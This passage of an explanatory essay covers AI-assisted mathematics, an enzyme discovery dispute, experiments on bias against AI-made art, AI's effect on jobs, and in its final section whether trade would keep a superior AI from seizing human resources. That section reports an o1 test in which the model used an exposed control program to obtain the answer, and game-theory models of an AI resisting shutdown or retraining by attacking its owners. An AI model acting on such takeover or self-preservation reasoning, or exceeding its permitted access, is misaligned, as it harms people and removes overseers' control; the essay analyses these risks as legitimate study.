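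The 722 manuscripts are more uneven. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them. The three withdrawn manuscripts all had the same sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He is more worried about the majority that have no Lean proof, and wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

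Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. The questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to a journalist who asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already both come up with mathematical questions and answer them.

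### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies tight limits on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied several key steps, in parts of the argument where he admitted he was not yet an expert.

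*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. It is wrong only if all of them missed the same mistake, which is very unlikely.

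Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that such a proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. Forshaw (2026) quotes the institute's president in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* as saying that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

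Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People using AI soon found possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have not yet learned much about why. Alpöge admits that his code is "full of garbage". Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November some of his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to help clean it up, producing a version with about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an explanation that people can read, but the second draft, at 265 pages, is still incomplete.

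### The enzyme dispute

Biologists have nothing like Lean, so they find it harder to establish what an AI system has discovered. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours. They found 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual example.

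The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing, but Anthropic hasn't established what the pattern does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years but hadn't published its findings. The team had shared its key findings with Anthropic by using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to those conversations (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026).

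If Mestre's team found the system first but Claude never saw the team's work, the discovery was, in Boden's terms, new to Claude but not new in history, like the sleep metaphor of the girl who had never read *Macbeth*. It would still be evidence of creativity. If Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's conversations, finding it would be closer to remembering. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the training data, and Anthropic has not published the exact prompts its scientists used.

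### Which kinds of creativity AI has shown

In 2009, Boden thought that combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers. AI has now clearly shown it, at least in mathematics. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge's breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several existing methods, and that Claude suggested an important idea for combining them. Mathematicians had not found that combination in 167 years, and Lean confirmed that it worked. The evidence from fiction is weaker, because models can connect distant ideas but may keep using the same ones.

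There is even more evidence of exploratory creativity. AlphaGo's move 37 was an early example. Other examples are the new passages that ChatGPT wrote in an existing author's style after fine-tuning, and the agents' large-scale search for enzymes. The Yang–Mills proof is another. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s to put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, on firm mathematical foundations. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, mathematicians lacked enough people able and willing to continue the work, and AI can supply a great deal of that kind of labour.

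Nobody has yet shown that AI is capable of transformational creativity. The Riemann proof is the best candidate. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Boden's terms, a new connection would be combinational, and only a new type of mathematics would be transformational. It is too early to say whether the proof contains a new type of mathematics. Alpöge thinks that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that the way mathematicians currently formulate it makes it hard. A better formulation might well count as a transformation, but his proof doesn't yet provide one.

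OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. This looks a little like Kekulé's discovery because it would remove a limit most experts had accepted. But computer scientists always knew the assumption was unproven, so testing it was already part of their field. The disproof would be a stronger example if it led to a new family of fast algorithms.

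To count as changing the space itself, a result should introduce a concept or method that the field's existing rules excluded or couldn't express. Other people should then find it useful for problems it wasn't designed to solve. Kekulé's ring passes this test because chemists later used it to understand many other compounds. The equivalent in art would be a style that other artists adopted and developed.

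This test is slow because others take years to adopt an idea. AI's best results in mathematics are only months old, so the lack of a confirmed example is weak evidence that AI can't produce one. A quicker test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1865, when Kekulé published his theory, and see whether it produced the idea that benzene is a ring. But there may be too little writing from that period to train a capable model, and a single later text in the training data could reveal the answer.

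### When it is fair to redefine creativity

People often stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Douglas Hofstadter described this in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, citing the computer scientist Larry Tesler's idea that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Creativity is especially easy to redefine because Boden's definition depends on what people value.

It is sometimes reasonable to change one's mind about what a test shows. Hofstadter guessed in the same book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing else of interest. Chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so it made sense to stop using it as one. It is fair to play down AI's scores on word-list tests for the same reason, because a list of random nouns could score as well.

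A redefinition of creativity is unfair if it would also exclude most of the people everyone considers creative. Dismissing the Riemann proof because it combined existing methods would also mean dismissing the work of most mathematicians, and of William Harvey, who did much the same when he compared the heart to a pump. Doctoral students still get credit for their proofs even though their supervisors often choose the problem and the approach, as Alpöge did here.

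The complaint that nobody fully understands the proof is fairer, because mathematicians were making it long before language models existed. Many objected in 1976 when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1994, William Thurston argued that mathematics is meant to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of that. By that standard, the Riemann proof is unfinished, however creative Claude was in helping to find it. But explaining the proof may not remain human work either, since Rubinstein is using Claude and two other AI systems to help him do it.

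## Whether people still pay for human work when AI can do it

People with a comparative advantage still need customers, as Simon's stenographers found. But customers may keep paying a person for something AI does better if they care that a person did it. How much they care matters most for work like fiction and music, which AI can already produce very cheaply.

### Telling people that AI made it

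To measure the preference for human work, researchers ask people to rate the same work but tell only some of them that AI made it, so any difference in the ratings comes from the label.

Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University combined 191 measurements from experiments of this kind on visual art, published between January 2017 and September 2024. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who saw an AI label found moderately less creativity and meaning in a picture. They also found it slightly less beautiful and judged its colours a little less favourably. The effect was weaker among younger people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. Many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may have provoked harsher reactions than presenting it as an artist's tool would have.

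*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower, and found it less authentic, when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. The researchers tried several ways of reducing this penalty, but it persisted. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so they measured reactions when chatbots were still new to most people.

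Language models show a similar bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes under false labels. Both the people and the models tended to favour passages labelled as human. If people let AI systems choose their books and music, human authors might keep some of their advantage.

It isn't clear whether people rate AI work lower or human work higher. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), songs labelled as soundtracks averaged a rating of 3.18, compared with 2.88 under an AI label and 2.87 with no label. A soundtrack label suggests a film as well as a composer, and the film association may have affected the ratings. But if the pattern is general, a company loses nothing by selling AI music without disclosing it, and musicians need a label that listeners trust.

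### What people actually pay

People can rate human work highly, or promise to pay more for it, without spending any money. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Experiments that ask people to give up money have had mixed results.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half the readers that the author Jason Brown had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. They then stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. Under the rules, a random draw would set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much would pay the price drawn and read on. Readers had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them, because a low offer would not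 reduce the price and could make them miss an ending they would have been willing to pay for.

The AI label lowered readers' ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but it changed their offers by only 0.2 cents, about 1%. It also made no clear difference to how long they spent reading or how many minutes of typing they would do to get the ending. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, yet even their offers were almost the same under both labels. However, everyone had already read half the story when they made their offers. A label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop, or to someone whose friends will see what they bought.

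Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music in *When Music is Made by AI*. The listeners generally couldn't tell AI songs from human ones, slightly preferred the AI songs and valued both equally. Learning that a song came from AI reduced both their enjoyment and the amount they would pay. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, by the same researchers, adds that pop listeners account for most of this drop. The researchers' earlier experiment with electronic dance music found no such drop, perhaps because fans of the genre have always expected machines to be involved.

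In a field study described in PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, visitors to an office building looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. Those who believed that AI had made the painting were less likely to donate. This is evidence about how strongly art moves people, but none of the visitors was buying the painting.

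Auctions come closer to an ordinary purchase. In the design described in *Valuing AI Art* (2026), four people bid for a print or for a mug with a haiku on it, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own offer decides whether they win but not what they pay, so it makes sense to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. The researchers predicted lower bids for AI work. An earlier laboratory experiment by Lane, Pickard and Walker, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production* (2025), had found no preference between the two. TUHH, the Hamburg University of Technology, has announced their follow-up, *A Silver Lining?* (2026).

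AI can also win customers by making a better product. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experimental market for simple computer games, consumers would pay an average of $0.47 for a game designed by AI and $0.37 for one designed by a person. These averages combine groups that were told different things about who designed the games, so they don't isolate the effect of a label. In a later round, consumers found the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished than those of amateurs and professionals. People designed better games after watching the AI design one, but consumers still offered less for them than for the AI's.

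The evidence suggests that a human label is worth some money in some markets, but less than people's ratings imply. Even a strong preference for human work may not be enough to keep an artist in business. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) found that people rated identical images lower when they were labeled as AI-made, especially on how expensive they looked. According to a Columbia Business School summary, people valued the AI-labeled art 62% less. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $26 for an artist's print and $10 for the same print by AI. If the artist has to charge $20 and the AI print costs $1, the buyer comes out $6 ahead with the artist's print and $9 ahead with the AI one. The buyer therefore chooses the AI print, despite valuing the artist's more than twice as highly.

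### When buyers can't tell

A preference for human work also can't help artists if buyers don't know which works were made by people. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked which were human. The median reader got 60% right, when guessing would have got 50%.

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 participants. People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. This gap appeared both for favourites made by AI and for those made by people. Those who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite less often than those who liked it most (47% compared with 60%). But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture and believed that a person had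 made it.

One explanation is that people treat being moved by a picture as a sign that a person made it. Another is that they enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with this data, because readers named their favourite after making all their guesses. Either way, a buyer who wants to support human artists may end up paying for AI work.

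Streaming makes this worse for musicians. Streaming services brought in $20.4 billion in 2024, and about 70% of that went to artists and their labels according to their share of streams. If AI songs attracted a tenth of all streams and total revenue stayed the same, about $1.4 billion a year would go to whoever uploaded them. This could happen even if nobody preferred AI music because, as Friedrichsen and colleagues point out, a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams.

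### What happened in chess

Computers have played chess better than people for decades, and free programs now beat every grandmaster, yet people still mostly watch human players. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Contests between programs are played at a far higher standard but attract a small audience.

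People still pay to watch other people play chess, even though machines are better at it. They want to see a player under pressure try to solve a problem that might be too hard, and they know roughly how hard it is because they have the same kind of brain as the player. But nobody needs to pay a grandmaster just to find the best move, because a phone does it for free.

People buy most intellectual work mainly for the result. A company that orders a translation or a tax return wants the finished document, and few people would watch somebody produce it. Novels and songs are harder to classify. Many readers follow an author's life and go to hear them speak, but others just want a good thriller.

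Human chess also depends on stopping players from using computers to cheat. Organisers scan players for hidden devices, and websites close accounts when they detect a player using a chess program. Organisers and websites can check this because the players sit in one room or play on one website. It would be much harder to check how somebody wrote a novel at home over two years.

### How many people could live on it

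In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs discuss jobs that could keep their value because a person does them. Thompson and colleagues gave athletes as an example, while Restrepo thought a good enough AI therapist could make up for not being human.

They disagree over whether patients would still choose a human therapist if AI became much better or cheaper. If patients would do so however large the difference, therapists would be like athletes. But if a patient would pay only $50 more per session for a human, a therapist who charges $100 would lose that patient to an equally good AI that costs $5. The label experiments support Restrepo's view, at least for stories and pictures, because they found only modest preferences for human work. Those results may not apply to therapy, which involves a relationship, and nobody has run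 an equivalent experiment with patients over several years.

Restrepo expects some supplementary work to stay human because the compute has better uses, regardless of what customers prefer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that Restrepo counts live performance as such work. The wage ceiling would still limit what these jobs pay.

The number of jobs depends on the share of income people spend on human work. Suppose national income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and AI raises it to 1,000. If people spend 5% of the new income on work they want a person to do, workers receive 50 in total, compared with 60 before. If they spend 0.5%, workers receive 5. No label experiment measures this share, because each one covers a single purchase.

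Fewer people share the money spent on human work when one person can serve a large audience. The United States has only about 20,000 professional athletes, because millions can watch the same match. It has about 17 million jobs in leisure and hospitality, roughly a tenth of all jobs, partly because a waiter can look after only a few tables. Books and recorded music are more like sport. If readers insisted on human authors, most of their money could still go to a few famous ones.

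Some people would also do creative work for free. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people whose basic needs are met may want work that lets them express themselves or keep learning. In the experiment with computer games, 81% of the designers were willing to pay to have their game posted on a public website. This is good for human creativity, but it makes earning a living from creative work harder, because professionals compete with people who don't need the money as well as with AI.

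### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Freelance websites are a good place to look for early effects because clients there buy short, self-contained jobs and can stop at any time. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared job posts before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within eight months, posts for writing fell about 30% and posts for software and web development fell about 21%, relative to posts for work that ChatGPT could do less of, such as audio and video. Image generators had a similar effect, with posts for image creation down about 17%.

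*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, writers and editors on the freelancing website Upwork got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned about 5% less. A good record didn't protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more.

Both studies compare one kind of work with another, so part of the difference could come from clients moving their spending between the two. They also cover the first months after the release of a weak chatbot. But they show that many clients who had been paying people for text were happy with a substitute once it was nearly free, which is hard to reconcile with 72.9% of people being willing to pay more for human work.

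### Tests built from paid jobs

Two tests use tasks that professionals do for money, and they define success differently. For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared an AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which, and the AI succeeded if they judged its version at least as good. The best model at the time succeeded in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

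*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including video animations, architectural plans and small games. Each project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours on average. An AI system succeeds if evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

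The two results are compatible, because longer projects give an AI more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and the AI gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets all ten right only 2.8% of the time. If it got each part right 95% of the time, it would complete 60% of the projects, so scores can rise quickly. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the early scores on both tests are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

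Both tests also give the AI complete instructions, so they leave out the work of finding out what a vague client wants and dealing with clients who change their minds.

### Young workers

The clearest sign of AI in employment figures is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who track American payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread job losses.

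Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, reach a similar conclusion from the American government's monthly labour survey. They split the work of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 tasks and had language models rate how much of each AI could do at different dates. They then checked whether employment had changed most where the ratings had risen most.

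Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in an occupation's AI exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. Total employment in exposed occupations didn't change significantly. Young people hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% drop among them reduces the total by only 2%, which is hard to detect.

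Most of the young people affected were people without a degree in office and customer service work, although graduates and programmers get most of the attention. Their unemployment didn't rise, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners instead of firing people. Meanwhile, graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

This helps explain why another study seems to disagree. Fairlie and Wu found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates up to the summer of 2026. If most of the missing jobs were for people without degrees, and those people found other work or never started looking, graduate unemployment would show little of the change. But data from the Nordic countries show little effect on young workers with or without degrees, and it isn't obvious why AI would affect beginners in America but not in Finland.

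Several economists blame the decline among young workers on something other than AI, such as remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues aren't in the office, so employers might have stopped hiring them even without AI. Dominski and colleagues tested this using survey questions about working from home. The decline was almost unchanged when they compared occupations in which remote work had changed by the same amount, but it shrank by up to half when they also compared only occupations with the same level of remote work.

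Remote work could explain a large part of the decline, but probably not all of it. The same method showed no such pattern between 2017 and 2022, and the decline was larger in the periods ending in 2026 than in those ending in 2025, when AI was less capable. That timing fits AI better than remote work, which spread mostly in 2020. Dominski and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

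### More code than software

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, so their output gives an idea of what happens when AI takes over part of a job. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

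Amdahl's law gives one possible reason. If writing code was 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30% if nothing else changed. The other 64% is work like deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Some of the extra code may also create more work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The projects produced much more code for a month or two, but the code became more complicated and stayed that way.

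As long as people still have to do the other 64%, AI makes them more productive and gives employers a reason to keep them. Pay can even rise for work that AI companies can't yet automate. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that construction workers on American data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects.

None of this would last if AI learned to do the rest of the job as well. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of AGI in 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so data from the early years would give no sign of trouble. Today's stable employment is consistent with that scenario and with one where AI never gets much further. Employment in the two scenarios would start to differ if AI took over the reviewing and deciding that experienced staff do now. Graduates in their thirties and forties would then stop gaining jobs in exposed occupations and start losing them, as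 the under-30s already have.

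## Whether gains from trade would protect people from a more powerful AI

In every wage example so far, an AI's owner had to pay for human work. An AI much more powerful than people might be able to force them to work without pay, or take the land, energy and computers they own.

Some people think a more powerful AI would have no good reason to attack humans. Fighting is risky and destroys things that both sides could use, while trade makes both sides better off and can go on indefinitely. If people keep a comparative advantage even when AI is better at everything, an AI that wiped them out would lose a useful supplier. Others argue that the solar system has so much energy and material that a superintelligence could easily leave people the little they need.

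### Sunlight for Earth

Yudkowsky replied to both arguments in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

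People might offer to work in return for the sunlight. The AI would accept only if their work was worth more to it than what it could make with the same light, and if it couldn't get that work done some other way with fewer resources. Ricardo's principle doesn't imply either condition, because it only covers how two producers should divide up work when each keeps its own resources. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans but could gain more by taking the land.

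The fraction's small size can also help people. If the AI cared about them even slightly, or if removing them would use more than one part in 2.2 billion of its income, it would do better to leave the gap. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with very few of its resources. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he argues that something other than the size of the solar system would have to make the AI want to keep them alive.

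He also has to explain why an AI would want all the Sun's light. His simplest answer is that if a company built an AI that went off to live in the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds an example from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which had to break into software that failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software that handed over the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources, because the model was still doing the task it had been given.

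### Trade, ignore or take

Under comparative advantage, both sides do better by trading than by being left alone, provided that each owns its labour and land and can refuse a bad offer. If England conquered Portugal in Ricardo's example, it could still use comparative advantage to decide what work to give the Portuguese, but it wouldn't have to share the gains with them. Horses similarly didn't own themselves and couldn't turn down work, so the collapse in their numbers isn't a counterexample to Ricardo.

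A stronger party can trade with a weaker one, ignore it or take what it has. Suppose the AI in the earlier example of designs and pages acts for itself, has 10 hours, and wants 750 edited pages and as many designs as possible. If it ignores the person, it can make 25 designs. If it gives the person 3 designs an hour to edit for 10 hours, it has 45 left. But suppose the electricity that keeps the person alive could run the AI for another 10 hours, and seizing it would take 3 hours of the AI's time. The AI would then get 95 designs by taking the electricity.

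The other columns show what happens if the AI improves and the wage stays the same:

| | Original AI | Ten times as fast at design only | Ten times as fast at both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs if it ignores the person | 25 | 250 | 925 |
| Designs if it trades | 45 | 720 | 945 |
| Designs if it takes the electricity | 95 | 950 | 1,625 |
| Hours a fight must cost before trade is better | 8 | 5.3 | 9.8 |

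In every column, the AI gains more from trading with the person than from ignoring them, as Ricardo's principle implies, but it gains even more from taking the electricity. The last row shows how much the AI would have to lose in a fight for trade to be the better choice. If the AI improves only at design, the person's editing becomes much more valuable to it, so a smaller loss is enough to deter it. If it improves at both tasks, the person adds hardly anything, while the electricity is worth ten times as much as before.

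### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the fact that we don't trade with ants is a misleading reason to doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us, though doubters often cite it. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) lists jobs that ants could do well but that nobody can force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

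Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want, and because an ant may not be able to remember and keep an agreement. Even a very simple deal would help both sides. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, people wouldn't need to poison them.

People and AI can already communicate, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. But Grace accepts that the comparison also fails in a way that is worse for people, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can.

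Communication also isn't enough to make trade fair. A farmer can direct a sheepdog precisely, and its work is valuable, but the farmer decides what it gets in return because the dog can't work for a neighbour instead. Newman pointed out that even cheap human work may not be worth the time it takes to explain.

### A game of attack and trade

Even if people have something to offer, an AI has to trust them to keep their side of a bargain. Under current law it has little reason to, because an AI is its owner's property and can't make a contract. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes conflict more likely, and that people would be safer if AI systems had some legal rights.

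They consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner would like to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, has a reason to prevent this. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
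|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So people do better by attacking either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

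Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A treaty wouldn't help much either, since the winner of a war would leave the loser no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce. For example, people might give an AI some compute to use as it likes in return for designing a vaccine. For such contracts to be worth having, the AI would also need the right to own property and to sue anyone who damaged it.

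In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. Because trade can continue while a successful attack can happen only once, each side has earned more after 1,667 deals than it could have won by attacking.

This doesn't make peace certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so each side needs to believe the other prefers trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still control AI without them. This would be more convincing than a promise because people would be giving up some of the value of the AI's work.

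They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, both sides were people who could do similar work, so the results are weak evidence of how a partner that might soon need nothing from the other would behave.

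### What happens as people contribute less

The figure of 1,667 deals is less reassuring than it looks because the model gives a successful attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had already earned from trade. A real AI would probably keep those earnings, so at any moment it would gain more from a successful attack than from continuing to trade if the remaining trade was worth less than 5,000.

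In the model, the 5,000 is also a one-time gain, but captured power stations and chip factories would keep producing. If they gave the attacker another 2 per round, trade would take 5,000 rounds to catch up, and at 3 per round it never would.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each round is worth at least 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, all future trade together is worth no more than 5,000, however long it continues. The same arithmetic applies if people's work becomes less useful to the AI over time:

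| Fall in the value of trade each round | Value of all future trade | AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Trade |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | Trade for about 18,000 rounds, then attack |
| 0.06% | 5,000 | Either |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Attack |
| 1% | 300 | Attack |

In the second row, the AI trades peacefully for a long time, until the remaining trade is worth less to it than an attack. If people can foresee this, they have a reason to attack first, which gives the AI a reason to attack before they do. Peace could therefore break down well before people's work stops being useful.

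Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights stop protecting people once people have nothing to offer. Like Smith, they expect people to have something to offer for a long time, because a more capable AI gives up more by using its compute on minor jobs. The example of designs and pages supports this expectation only if the AI improves mainly at the work it values most.

They also accept, as Smith does, that the argument fails if energy is what limits the AI, which would then gain by seizing the power supply. (They suggest that a sufficiently capable AI might solve this by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource.)

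Their proposals include banning AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and possibly from getting better at tasks that people still do best. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property or its right to make contracts. Such rules could keep the value of trade from falling, but only by slowing the self-improvement that would make AI more powerful than people. The penalties would also stop deterring an AI that no longer valued trade.

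### The cost of a fight

Trade can be the AI's better choice even when people contribute little, if it would lose enough by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side's expected share is 40% of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

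How people and the AI would divide resources in peace, though, depends on who would win a war. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect to end up with 99%, so it would keep the peace only if people settled for 1% or less. In a far richer world, 1% might be plenty. But people could keep at most what the AI would save by not fighting, and that amount would shrink as its weapons improved.

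People could try to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot in a conflict with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt the AI much more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But an accident could trigger the system, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before doing anything else.

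AI currently depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, so a more powerful AI would harm itself by harming people, even without a system to protect them. This will hold only until machines can do that work.

### When there are many AIs

The model treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AI, since a million copies of one system might share the same goals and act together. If there were many AIs with different goals, people might be safer. A weaker AI would have a reason to defend everybody's property, because a stronger AI that had robbed people might rob it next. Rival AIs could also offer people better terms to compete for their work.

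But AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. European states signed treaties with each other while taking land in the Americas. And if only one powerful AI wanted Earth's sunlight, people would still be at risk unless the other AIs were willing and able to stop it.

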